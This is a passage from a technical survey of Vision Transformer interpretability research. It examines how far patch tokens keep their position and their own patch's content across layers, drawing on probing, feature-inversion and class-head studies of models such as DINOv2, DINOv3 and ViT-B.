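When the rebuilding happens depends on the model. DINOv3 kept 85% of its normal correlation with rotations in only the first six blocks, and 50% with rotations in only the last six. A supervised rotary ViT-B kept 48% and 71%, respectively.

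Rotations encode only offsets, but a probe can still read an absolute row from a rotary model, mostly because the image has a border. After four blocks, row and column probes were 95–100% accurate for patches on the edge but only 14–56% accurate for patches in the middle. A head that favours the patch to the left has nothing to attend to at the left edge, so its weight must go elsewhere, which marks the token as an edge token. Later blocks could then pass this mark inwards, which would fit the steady drop in probe accuracy with distance from the edge. The class token and registers, which the model doesn't rotate, add to the signal, but accuracy at the edge was still 72–91% when patches couldn't attend to them.

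The hybrid model shows that a network may not be able to use a token's position even when that position can still be read from the token. Turning off the model's rotations slightly raised exact-position accuracy after four blocks, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. The added embedding kept each token's grid cell readable, but the classifier still needed the rotations.

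### From an exact cell to two coordinates

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates position from content by averaging over images. For the token $z_p(x)$ at position $p$ in image $x$,

$$z_p(x) = \mu + \mu_p + c_p(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average token over all images and positions, $\mu_p$ is the average token at position $p$ minus $\mu$, and $c_p(x)$ is the remainder, which the paper treats as content. The analysis uses 5,000 ImageNet images and two models, a supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2.

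Linear probes on the whole tokens had nearly perfect accuracy in early layers and fell to about 20% in the deepest layers of both models, though accuracy was much higher for DINOv2 than for the other model in layers 5 to 8. Probes on the content part performed at chance, largely because subtracting each position's average token removes the differences a linear probe relies on. A nonlinear probe might still recover position from the content part. The positional part also contains some information about content, because the average token near the top of a photograph reflects how often photographs have sky there.

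In DINOv2, the positional vectors $\mu_p$ formed a flat sheet at every layer, with neighbouring patches next to each other. But in the supervised model, the sheet had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) also studied DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They could read a token's exact position up to layer 8, after which accuracy dropped sharply. The number of dimensions encoding position fell from many in early layers to about two in the last ones. They compare this to a change from a separate code for each place to two continuous values, one for horizontal position and one for vertical.

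A probe can predict a token's row and column closely and still miss its exact cell. Suppose its row and column errors on a 14 by 14 grid are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one patch. Away from the edges, it would name the right cell only about 15% of the time, yet it would explain 94% of the variation in the coordinates ($R^2 = 0.94$). An error of one patch hardly matters for a coarse heatmap, so a low exact-cell score can make a deep token look less local than it is.

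### Position in DINO features

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured this coarser kind of position in *What DINO Saw* by training linear probes to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from the model's final features. They tested the probes mainly on 100 microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom, and repeated the test on white noise.

| Model | Encoding | $R^2$, microscope images | $R^2$, white noise |
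|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, Small+ | Rotary | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2, Small | Learned | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder, Base | Learned | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Segment Anything | Learned | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| DINO, Base | Learned | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| CLIP, Base | Learned | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| EVA02, Base | Rotary | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Supervised ViT, Base | Learned | 0.07 | −0.05 |

An $R^2$ of 0.97 corresponds to a typical error of about 5% of the image's width, and 0.86 to about 11%. Always guessing the centre would give an error of 29%, and CLIP's score corresponds to 27%. The low scores show that position isn't prominent in those models' final tokens, but they don't prove that it is absent, because each probe was trained on only about 2.5% of the patches.

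Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training preserves position more strongly, but they acknowledge that Segment Anything complicates this. It started as a masked autoencoder and then learned to outline objects from labelled examples, so its position signal could come from either stage.

DINOv3 and EVA02 both encode position with rotations but are at opposite ends of the table, so the type of encoding alone doesn't determine the result. It may still affect how the signal changes with depth. Individual channels became less positional in DINOv2's later layers and more positional in DINOv3's. *AutoRASOR* (2026) reports the same increase in DINOv3, on 45 microscope images.

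This bias causes practical errors. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, used DINOv3 to find the patches in one image that match a marked object in another. Patches on the left of one image tended to match patches on the left of the other whatever they showed, especially where the second image was featureless. To remove the bias, the team ran a noise image through the model and took the main directions $B$ in which its tokens varied. They then projected those directions out of the features $F$ of real images:

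$$\tilde F = F(I - BB^\top).$$

*Lens* (2026) uses this correction to search satellite images and reports a gain of 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points on a benchmark for matching points between images. *DINO-KNN* (2026) also applies it, computing $B$ once for all images. Cuttano and colleagues kept the original features for grouping patches *within* an image, where the positional signal helps.

Pawlowsky and colleagues changed the model instead. They replaced the position encoding with a two-dimensional form of ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the patches:

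$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\, d_{ij}.$$

In some models, distances between patches wrap around, so the left edge of the grid counts as next to the right edge. This removes the border, which rotary models use as a reference for absolute position. In a test with a single attention layer and a fixed random input, learned and rotary encodings could produce a map of coordinates, but ALiBi could not.

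They then fine-tuned DINOv2 with ALiBi to reproduce its original features with the four most positional channels set to zero. On the microscope images, $R^2$ fell from 0.86 to −0.06, slightly worse than always guessing the average position. Zeroing those four channels without retraining had lowered it only to 0.84. Segmentation accuracy on the standard benchmarks stayed about the same. On an enlarged photograph, though, the new model's features followed local colour and texture more than whole objects, so removing position has a drawback.

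### An address is not a description

White noise is the clearest case of tokens encoding position without content. A patch of noise contains nothing recognisable, yet its position can be read almost perfectly from DINOv3's final tokens.

A position probe therefore can't show that a token has kept its content. The probe is trained to give the same answer for a given slot in every image, so it learns to ignore whatever changes between images. If a model replaced each token with its position vector alone, the probe would score perfectly even though the tokens held no information about the image. A good score also doesn't show that a token's features describe its own patch. DINOv2, for example, has what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features, which are active on tokens away from an object, but only when the object is in the image.

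Similarity between neighbouring tokens is no more reliable as evidence, because it can come from position alone. Mannes and colleagues shuffled the patches of an image, then replaced the output of the first feed-forward step with the output from the unshuffled image. In the supervised model, this brought the similarity-distance correlation after five blocks back to 0.715. Using the output from a different image gave a similar correlation of 0.732, even though classification accuracy fell from 48.3% to 0.6%.

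Shi and colleagues ran the opposite test, with the same pixels at different positions. They cut two overlapping crops from each image, offset by one to three patches, and compared the tokens for the shared pixels. At an offset of three, the average cosine similarity was 0.66 in DINOv3 and 0.74 in a supervised ViT. Giving the shared pixels the same positions in both crops raised these to 0.96 and 0.93. The same change raised DINOv2's similarity only from 0.53 to 0.58, and it lowered the similarity in one model, SigLIP2. The crops still differed outside the overlap, so attention could have brought information from different surroundings into the shared tokens.

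When Fel and colleagues removed the positional directions from DINOv2's tokens, maps of the main remaining directions still changed smoothly across the image and followed the outlines of objects. Position therefore doesn't account for all of the smoothness, and a smooth map alone can't show what made it smooth. A test of content has to tell apart tokens that share a position, such as the tokens in slot 5 of many different images. Matching a deep token to its own input among the other tokens of the same image is a weaker test, because the position vector alone could give the right match.

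## Can a deep token be traced back to the content of its own patch?

In a language model, a deep token can usually be traced back to its own input token, but no published study appears to have run the same test on a Vision Transformer. The nearest evidence from images shows that deep tokens keep some of their own patch's appearance. How much they keep depends on the model, the layer and the decoder. Even a token that keeps some of this appearance may be hard to match with the same patch in another view of the scene.

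### Finding a word again in BERT

Brunner and colleagues devised the test for BERT, whose tokens stand for words and parts of words. The token $e_i^l$, at position $i$ in layer $l$, is identifiable if

$$\mathrm{NN}\big(g_l(e_i^l)\big) = x_i.$$

The function $g_l$ maps tokens from layer $l$ back into the input space, and NN picks the closest input vector in the same text. The identifiability rate is the percentage of tokens for which NN picks the right input.

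The team ran 408 short texts, with 58 tokens on average, through BERT. They trained a separate map for each of the 12 layers and tested it on texts it hadn't seen. In the last layer, a linear map recovered 93% of the tokens when the lookup compared vectors only by direction, while guessing would recover about 1.7%.

Comparing tokens directly with the inputs, without a map, worked well only up to layer 4, and the success rate then fell steadily. So most of the identity information was still there in the late layers, but in a different form. A map trained on layer 1 correctly identified fewer than 70% of the tokens in layers 11 and 12.

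Each input $x_i$ includes a position vector, which could explain some of this success. Brunner and colleagues doubt that the position vector explains all of it, because earlier work found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

### How much of a token comes from its own word

The lookup doesn't measure how much of a deep token comes from its own input. For that, the same team introduced Hidden Token Attribution, which uses gradients. The contribution of input $i$ to the deep token at position $j$ is

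$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert_2}.$$

The numerator is large if a small change to input $i$ would change the deep token a lot. Dividing it by the total over all inputs gives a share between 0 and 1, and $c_{j,j}^l$ is the share for the token's own input.

| BERT layer | Median share of the token's own input | Tokens to which another input contributes more |
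|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

A word's share in its own last-layer token is still typically about six times the 1.7% it would have if all 58 inputs contributed equally. Most of the rest comes from nearby words, a pattern that BERT must have learned.

### Why recoverable and dominant are different properties

In BERT's last layer, another input contributes more than the token's own input for 30% of tokens, yet the lookup fails for only 7%. So for at least 23% of tokens, the lookup finds the right input even though a different one contributes more.

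A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the input vectors use only the first half of a token's dimensions, and that an attention head copies another word $x_j$ into the second half, using a rotation $R$:

$$z_i = 0.3\,x_i + 0.7\,R x_j.$$

Hidden Token Attribution assigns 30% of the token to its own input and 70% to the other word. But a linear map that uses only the first half of the token returns $0.3\,x_i$, which points in the same direction as $x_i$, so the lookup succeeds every time. Recovering a token's input therefore depends less on how much other information the token has absorbed than on whether that information overlaps with the directions that hold the input.

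Conversely, a token that keeps only its patch's average brightness depends entirely on that patch, but the lookup may still fail. Gradients can also miss a real influence. If a patch switches a feed-forward unit fully off, small changes to the patch no longer affect that unit, so the gradient is zero even though the patch caused the unit's state.

The lookup is also an easy test to pass. Picking one patch out of 196 takes 7.6 bits of information, while the patch itself has 768 colour values of 8 bits each, or 6,144 bits. A token could pass by keeping a rough colour and the direction of one edge.

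### What changes with images

Most words in a sentence differ from each other, but an image may contain fifty nearly identical patches of sky. Even if a token encodes its own patch perfectly, the lookup might still pick the patch next to it. Counting that as a failure would understate how local the token is.

Position can cause the opposite error, a false positive. In a ViT with added position vectors, the lookup's targets also contain those vectors, so a token that kept its grid position but none of its patch's content could still match the right target.

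Information about the whole scene can also help predict a patch's content. A token that encodes "beach" and "top row" is enough to predict a pale blue patch, even if it retains nothing from the patch itself.

Several studies come close to measuring one of these quantities on a ViT:

- The effective receptive fields of Raghu and colleagues use the same kind of gradient as Hidden Token Attribution, but they describe the average central token and don't give each token's own share.
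- *Token Transformation Matters* (2024) builds a matrix of every input token's influence on every output token in a ViT, and uses it to draw heatmaps.
- *SAP-ViT* (2026), a classifier for medical images, compares part of a final token with all the input patches. It first estimates what the token contains *beyond* its own patch, so a match shows where the added context came from.
- *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) reports a "class identifiability rate" for patch tokens, but this measures whether the image's class can be read from a token, not which patch the token came from.

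*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) extends Hidden Token Attribution to single attention heads, again in BERT.

### An experiment that would settle it

To run the lookup on a ViT, the map should predict patch embeddings from before the model adds position vectors. The same map should be used for all 196 grid cells and tested on images it wasn't trained on. It then can't score well by returning a position vector, but it could still do so by predicting a typical patch for the scene and the cell.

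A swap experiment would fill one cell of a photograph with 196 different patches in turn, each from the same cell of another photograph. It would run the ViT on every version and use the lookup to identify the inserted patch from the deep token for that cell alone. Because the position and the rest of the photograph stay the same, correct identification must depend on the patch's content. Pasted patches won't fit their surroundings, and the model may process them unusually, so the experiment should also include unedited photographs.

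The result needs several comparisons:

- *Other tokens.* The same test on the token next door and on the class token would show whether the content stayed in its own token or simply spread everywhere.
- *Near-duplicates.* Reporting the rate separately for distinctive and plain patches would keep fifty pieces of sky from dominating the result.
- *Shuffled targets.* A map trained on the wrong patches should do no better than chance.
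- *A model without mixing.* Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, fine-tuned a ViT in which patch tokens could not attend to each other and only the class token gathered information. It still classified about 69% of ImageNet images correctly. Each patch token in such a model depends on its own patch alone, so any failed lookups must come from content that the feed-forward steps discarded.

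Computing Hidden Token Attribution for the same tokens would then show how often a ViT token is recoverable even though its own patch does not dominate it. This is true of at least 23% of BERT's last-layer tokens.

### Rebuilding the image from deep layers

Feature inversion is a more visual test. Researchers freeze a model and train a second network, the inverter, to reconstruct the input image from the tokens at some layer. Anything the reconstruction gets right, beyond what could be guessed, must have been in the tokens.

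The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For colour values between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error MSE, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} (1/\mathrm{MSE}).$$

A score of 40 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 1% of the colour range, and 20 decibels to 10%.

Rathjens and colleagues reconstructed ImageNet images from the patch embeddings of ViT-B/16 with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 38.3 decibels. Reconstructions from the last block's output still reached 22.2 decibels, a typical error of about 8% of the pixel range. When they ran the ViT on the reconstructions, it correctly classified 84% of those made from patch embeddings and 60% of those made from the last block's output. For DeiT III, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe, the last-block figures were 24.0 decibels and 67%.

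The team also recoloured objects before running the models. A stop sign painted green stayed green in reconstructions from the ViT's last block, so the tokens there had kept its actual colour. In the later stages of DETR, an object detector that puts a convolutional network in front of its transformer, the sign drifted back to red, the usual colour of stop signs.

In *UniSpace*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how image detail is lost across the layers of SigLIP2, which is trained mainly on pairs of images and captions. From the patch embeddings to the last layer, the quality of images reconstructed from the tokens fell from 39.29 to 20.96 decibels, while classification accuracy rose from 0.93% to 81.29%.

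Yan and colleagues then swapped the trained patch embedding for a random one and left every later block unchanged. Reconstruction from the last layer improved to 24.66 decibels, so the later blocks can carry more pixel detail than they normally do. They conclude that the trained embedding puts patches into a form that later blocks recognise and reduce to their meaning, while randomly embedded patches pass through the residual stream with more of their detail intact. The random embedding ruins the model for recognition, so it is useful only as a diagnostic.

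*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov et al., 2025) compared SigLIP with SigLIP2 and found that encoders trained on image-based tasks retain significantly more image information than those trained only to match images with text.

### One token or all of them

A good reconstruction shows that the tokens *together* contain the image. It doesn't show that each token contains its own patch, because most inverters can use all the tokens to draw every patch. Write $z_1, \dots, z_{196}$ for the deep tokens and $p_i$ for the patch at cell $i$. The two kinds of inverter are

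$$(\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_{196}) = D_{\text{all}}(z_1, \dots, z_{196}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat p_i = D_{\text{one}}(z_i).$$

If a ViT moved each patch's content into the token on the opposite side of the image, $D_{\text{all}}$ could learn to reverse the swap and reconstruct the image perfectly. But $D_{\text{one}}$ would fail, and a heatmap over this model's tokens would put every value in the wrong place.

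An inverter that uses all the available tokens together can reconstruct even patches whose tokens are missing. *Position Matters* (2026) describes an attack that recovers private images from ViT tokens after a defender has deleted some tokens and shuffled the rest. The attack predicts where each remaining token belongs, fills the gaps with a masked autoencoder, and decodes the full set. The reconstruction of a deleted token's patch can only come from other tokens and from what the attacker's networks learned about images in general.

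Rathjens and colleagues showed the difference by replacing a random 20% of tokens with identical noise. In DETR, the inverter filled the affected areas with plausible content, so nobody could tell from the picture which tokens were noise. When they limited the inverter's final stage to one token per patch, image quality dropped sharply but the damaged patches became visible.

In ViT-B/16, the noise appeared in exactly the affected patches, even though this inverter could also combine tokens. The result was the same when the noise was added before the first block and passed through the whole encoder. This is good evidence that the tokens stay tied to their own patches, though it comes from inspecting example photographs. The ViT inverter's lack of training on noise does not by itself explain the result, because DETR's inverter had not been trained on noise either and still filled in the affected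 patches.

Using only a patch's own token, Krishna Kumar's linear decoder recovered very little from ViT-B/16's last block, even though Rathjens and colleagues reconstructed recognisable photographs from a model with the same architecture. Combining all the tokens in a fixed pattern barely raised the linear decoder's score, so access to more tokens can't fully explain the difference. Rathjens and colleagues' inverter is also nonlinear and can combine tokens differently for each image, and the two models may have been trained differently. Testing a nonlinear decoder that sees only one ViT token would help separate these explanations.

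Rathjens and colleagues came close to testing this by feeding tokens from intermediate ViT layers into a small inverter trained only on patch embeddings. The reconstructed images broke up into tiles, probably because this inverter works locally, but shapes and colours were still discernible. Like the BERT lookup without a map, this test understates what the tokens hold, because the inverter was not adapted to deeper layers.

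In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained a linear decoder to predict a patch's pixels from its final token in the largest DINOv2 model. The error was 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens, the small minority with unusually long vectors. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on more models. For ordinary tokens, the errors were 337 for the largest DINOv2, 383 for the smallest, 573 for a CLIP model and 801 for DeiT III. Since 337 is almost exactly the square of 18.38, the two results for the largest DINOv2 probably differ only in unit.

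Neither team reports the error from always predicting an average patch, so these numbers don't show how much of a patch's content survives in its deep token. The comparison between models is also uneven, because DINOv2's patches cover smaller parts of the scene, which tend to be more uniform and easier to predict. The baselines that Baxevanakis and colleagues give for guessing position imply a 37 by 37 grid for DINOv2 and a 14 by 14 grid for the CLIP model and DeiT III.

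### Keeping a patch's appearance and finding it again

Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute DINOv2's lower errors to iBOT, its loss on individual patch tokens. iBOT hides some patches and trains the model to predict, for each one, the token that a slowly updated copy of the model computes from the full view. Because the target is a token and not the pixels, the model can succeed by predicting what kind of thing is there, without predicting fine detail.

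Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested iBOT's effect in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*. They trained ViTs of four sizes on ImageNet for 300 epochs, once with DINO alone and once with iBOT added, and kept the other settings the same. They then measured two kinds of locality.

*Appearance decodability* uses a linear decoder that takes a single frozen token as input. It predicts 122 numbers computed from the token's own patch, in six groups: average colour, the spread of colour values, edge directions, coarse versus fine variation, small-scale texture, and the 64 main components of the raw pixels. The team fitted a decoder for each layer on 10,000 images and measured its $R^2$ on another 10,000. As a check, they tested models trained to predict hidden pixels, and these scored well on raw pixels and average colour even in deep layers.

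*Correspondence* needs no decoder. The team cut a crop from a photograph, enlarged it to full size, and ran the model on both the crop and the photograph. They matched each token in the crop with the most similar token in the photograph and counted the match as correct if it fell inside the cropped area. The crops covered about 10% of the photograph, so random matching would be right about 10% of the time.

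| Model | Change in matching accuracy with iBOT | Change in appearance scores with iBOT |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | −11.8 points | Little overall; average colour and edges improve |
| ViT-B | −16.9 points | Little overall; average colour and edges improve |
| ViT-L | +3.3 points | All six groups fall |
| ViT-H | +4.0 points | All six groups fall |

These results are for the last block. In the two larger models, some appearance scores improved slightly in earlier layers, so the loss is concentrated near the end. The loss was largest for edges and texture in ViT-H. A lower score means that a linear decoder recovers less of the patch's appearance, but a nonlinear decoder might still recover it.

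The results only partly support Baxevanakis and colleagues' explanation. iBOT improved the decoding of average colour and edges in the smaller models, but in the larger ones it made every kind of appearance information harder to decode from the last block. The low pixel error of the largest DINOv2 therefore probably has another cause, such as its finer grid or its much larger training set.

More surprisingly, the smaller models' tokens described their own patches about as well as before, but were much less useful for finding the same patches in another view. The similarity maps suggest why. In ViT-B with DINO alone, a token on a window resembled other window tokens, while with iBOT it resembled tokens across most of the building. The token could still contain the window's colour and edges, but these details made up too little of the vector to affect its similarity to other tokens. A linear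 decoder could recover them because it can amplify a weak signal, which cosine similarity does not do.

This affects object tracking in video, where objects can be followed by matching patch tokens. On one benchmark for this task, ViT-B with iBOT tended to swap the labels of two similar dogs when one passed in front of the other. The larger models didn't have this problem, and iBOT raised their scores slightly, by 0.2 and 0.4 points.

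Tokens that mainly encode position can score well in a lookup within one image, but they can't on the correspondence test. The crop's patches are in new places on the grid, so these tokens would match the wrong part of the photograph. The test is also more lenient than token identifiability, since any match within the right area counts. Its results depend on the surroundings too, because the crop removes most of the context that attention could draw on.

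Weng and colleagues also tested whether Gram anchoring, a technique from DINOv3 that keeps the similarities between an image's patch tokens close to those of a reference model, restores what is lost when training with iBOT. They switched it on after 260 of the 300 epochs, using either an earlier checkpoint of the same model or a model trained with DINO alone as the starting reference.

In ViT-B, matching accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.1% with the first reference and to 40.8% with the second, close to the roughly 42% of DINO alone. Appearance scores changed little. In ViT-L, the first reference barely affected appearance scores. The second raised them in all six groups, though they stayed below those of DINO alone, and made matching worse. Weng and colleagues suggest that anchoring passes on whatever the reference preserves well, which for DINO is correspondence in small models and appearance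 in large ones. Anchoring also constrains only the similarities within a single view, so it does not directly train the model to represent the same patch similarly in two different views.

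## Does the last layer turn every patch token into a summary of the whole image?

In many ViTs trained on labels, most final patch tokens are enough to predict the image's class, but they aren't copies of one summary. Two early studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about these tokens. Raghu and colleagues found that the tokens still correspond to their own patches if the model classifies from a class token. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the tokens stay local only until the final block, after which "all tokens contain roughly identical information".

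The two results are partly compatible, because a token can encode the image's class and still reflect its own patch. But they imply very different accuracies for classifying an image from a single token, probably because the models were trained differently.

### Which patch does a final token resemble?

Raghu and colleagues compared tokens with patches using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same examples. Take $m$ images. Let each row of $X$ be the final token from one fixed grid cell in one image, and let each row of $Y$ be the pixels of one fixed patch in the same image. The tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then record how alike every pair of images is, judged by the token alone or by the patch alone. With $K'$ and $L'$ for the tables after centring, which subtracts the average token and the average patch,

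$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\langle K', L' \rangle}{\lVert K' \rVert \, \lVert L' \rVert},$$

where $\langle K', L' \rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The score is 1 if the tables agree up to scale and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the tokens doesn't change it, and the token and the patch can have different numbers of dimensions, so the comparison needs no trained decoder.

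A CKA match also can't come from position alone. All rows of $X$ come from the same cell, so any fixed code for that cell is the same in every row, and centring removes it.

The test covered ViTs of three sizes, pre-trained with a class token on JFT-300M. In the final block, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patches. Tokens at the edge also resembled other patches along the edge. This could happen even if each edge token described only its own patch, because photographs often have similar background along several edges, but the study didn't test this explanation. Tokens in the block before the last were similarly local, so these models didn't suddenly lose locality at the end.

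A ViT trained with global average pooling (GAP) localised much less, although the only other difference in training was a lower initial learning rate. This makes sense because only GAP classifies from the final patch tokens.

### How well can one token classify an image?

Raghu and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on single tokens of ViT-B/32, using ten labelled ImageNet images per class. For the final patch tokens of the class-token model, accuracy was about 6–10%, depending on the position. For those of the GAP model, it was 57–58%, and a single token worked about as well as the average of all of them. Accuracy was 39–44% one block earlier in the GAP model, so its last block made the tokens more informative about the class and more alike.

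The team suggests that single tokens in the class-token model classify poorly because they are still local. The average of that model's patch tokens classified as well as its class token until the last several layers, where the average stopped improving. Evidence about the class was therefore spread across the patch tokens, even though each one provided little of it.

### The class head on patch tokens

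Ghiasi and colleagues based their conclusion on ViT-B/16. Each of their feature maps shows how active one unit of a block's feed-forward step is at each patch. Up to block 11, these maps tended to follow regions of the image, as the gravel map does. In the last block, a unit that responded to shopping carts was about equally active at every patch.

To test this on more than a few examples, they took the images that activated each unit most and blacked out every patch where the unit was inactive. Then they blacked out a growing share of the active patches. If a unit responds to each patch's own content, blacking out 30% of the active patches should remove about 30% of the activity. In every layer except the last, activity fell in proportion to the share of active patches blacked out.

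They also took the classification head, which training had fitted only to the class token, and applied it unchanged to one patch token at a time:

| What the head reads | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, normal model | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| Class token, kept apart until block 12 | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| One patch token, average over positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
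| One patch token, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the last block acts as a learned form of average pooling. They suggest this happens because the model applies the same weights to the class token and the patch tokens, so an operation that gathers the whole image into the class token also gathers it into every patch token. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives this some support. It finds that attention markedly increases the similarity between class and patch tokens, although the normalisation before attention separates them.

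For the second row of the table, the team stopped patch tokens from attending to the class token in the first 11 blocks. In block 12, they inserted a class token that had passed through the earlier blocks without any patches, so it was the same for every image. That single block was enough for the class token to collect most of the information needed for classification.

The blog post *Lab Note* describes a less drastic version of this test on five ViTs. It swaps class tokens at random between the images in a batch of 128. Accuracy hardly changes unless the swap happens in the last layers, although a probe can recover some label information from the class token in earlier layers.

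Both tests show that the class token's essential processing happens in the late layers. They don't show that the patch tokens become summaries of the whole image, because the class token could also combine information from 196 patch tokens that each contain only local information.

### A token can hold the class and its own patch

The class-head result seems to contradict the CKA maps, but both could be true of the same token. Suppose that a final token has two parts with equal numbers of dimensions. One is a copy of its own patch, and the other is a summary of the image that is identical in all 196 tokens. Let the summary vary four times as much from image to image as the copy does, with the variation spread evenly over the dimensions of each part. If the patches and the summary are unrelated to each other, the token's CKA with its own patch is

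$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4^2}} \approx 0.24,$$

and its CKA with every other patch is 0. The map would have a clean peak in the right place, even though 80% of the token's variation is global. A head that reads only the summary would meanwhile give the same answer at every token. So the CKA maps can't rule out a large global part, and the class-head test can't show that the local part has gone.

Choosing one of 1,000 classes also requires only about 10 bits, so a vector of 768 numbers can hold the label and much else. Reconstructions and noise tests by Rathjens and colleagues suggest that published ViT-B/16 models do keep local content.

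The class-head scores are evidence that the patch tokens in an image are not identical. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig applied the head to the final patch tokens of seven ViTs, using ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. In ViT-B/16, the head scored the correct class highest for 67.04% of the tokens, and 97.45% of the images had at least one such token. These two figures would be equal if all the tokens in an image held the same information. For about 30% of all tokens, the head scored a wrong class highest but scored the correct class highest for another token in the same image.

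The errors also depended on what the patch showed. In ViT-B/32, the head was right for 71.91% of tokens on the object and 56.24% of those on the background. Even Ghiasi and colleagues' scores varied across the grid, with the best position more than 4 points above the average.

Much of the class information in these tokens comes from other patches. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patch tokens in ViT-B/32, the share of tokens with the right class fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about the rate expected from guessing. The model wasn't trained with this attention blocked, so the drop may exaggerate the effect. A token can also give the right class without receiving information from the object. When the object's tokens were removed from the input, 38.68% of the background tokens still gave the right class, presumably because it can be inferred from the surroundings.

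### Why the single-token scores differ so much

The toy example reconciles the CKA maps with the class-head test, but it can't explain the difference in accuracy. Raghu and colleagues' probe reached about 6–10% accuracy from the final patch tokens of a ViT-B/32 with a class token, while the class head reached 60.73% from a ViT-B/32 with the same basic design. The results for GAP models are close, at 57–58% with the probe and 52.09% with the head, so the conflict is mostly limited to models with a class token.

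| Possible explanation | What differs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model and patch size | Probes on ViT-B/32, first class-head test on ViT-B/16 | Tested; the head also works on ViT-B/32 |
| Pre-training data | JFT-300M or, probably, ImageNet-21k | Conjectured; no direct comparison |
| Fine-tuning on ImageNet | None for the probed models, probably yes for the others | Conjectured; indirect evidence against a large effect |
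| Type of readout | New probe from ten images per class, or the model's own head | Partly tested |
| Point of reading | Whole token, or units inside the feed-forward step | Conjectured, and relevant only to the feature maps |

Ghiasi and colleagues used published weights but don't describe how they were trained. According to Hugging Face's model description, *vit base patch16 384*, a released model from the same family was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. The weights Ghiasi and colleagues used were probably trained in a similar way.

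Pre-training data can change the result. Vilas and colleagues tested a ViT pre-trained on a version of ImageNet-21k with better labels, and 78.52% of its tokens gave the right class, 11 points more than in the standard ViT-B/16. That difference is much smaller than the gap between 6–10% and 60.73%, and the training recipe may have differed too.

The case for fine-tuning as the explanation is also incomplete. Fine-tuning teaches a model the classes that the test uses, which could push its final patch tokens towards those classes. But when Raghu and colleagues fine-tuned their JFT models on ImageNet, CKA showed only modest changes in each layer's representation. A modest change might still be enough, since the head's output depends on only certain directions in a token. For the same reason, the last block could make a patch token's class readable even if it barely changes the token overall.

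A probe trained on ten images per class is at a disadvantage against a head trained on the full training set, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ten images for each of 1,000 classes is 10,000 examples, and the same kind of probe worked well on the GAP model. Vilas and colleagues also trained such probes on every token position in their ViT-B/32, and in some inner layers these were more accurate than the class head. That comparison favours the probes, because the head was trained only on the final layer, but it does show that a few examples per class can be enough to find class information in a patch token.

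Where the tokens are read matters more for the shopping-cart map. That map shows one unit in the feed-forward step, which is part of what the block is about to add to the token, whereas the CKA maps use the whole token, including everything the skip connections carry forward. The unit's map can be uniform while the rest of the token still holds local content. Different reading points can't explain the classification scores, because the probe and the head both read the block's output.

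The final patch tokens may also differ between models simply because training doesn't constrain them when only the class token reaches the classifier. Two models could therefore classify equally well while their final patch tokens hold very different information. To test this, researchers would need to train several models that differ in one respect at a time, then apply CKA, the ten-image probe and the class head to the same tokens, and none of these studies applied all three.

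### What newer tests add

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, applied the class head to patch tokens in 25 classifiers. For each image, they checked whether the correct class scored higher on average for tokens on the object or for tokens on the background. In classifiers whose loss ignores the final patch tokens, they used tokens from one block earlier, though they report the same pattern in the last block.

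In several versions of ViT-B/16, the object scored higher than the background in about 98% of images. In four other classifiers, the background usually scored higher. Both results suggest that the tokens aren't interchangeable, because if they were, neither region should score higher so consistently. The measure ignores the size of the difference, so it can't show how similar the tokens are. *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* (2021) reports high similarity between patch tokens, with an average cosine similarity above 0.7 after the last layer of a 24-layer classifier.

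Schaffer and colleagues also found that accuracy does little to constrain these scores. In two DeiT classifiers trained on ImageNet that differed mainly in size, the object scored higher in 92.2% of images for the larger model and 1.4% for the smaller one. In experiments on synthetic images, changing only the random seed could reverse the pattern. These results make it more plausible, but don't prove, that the early studies disagreed because their models had learned different solutions.

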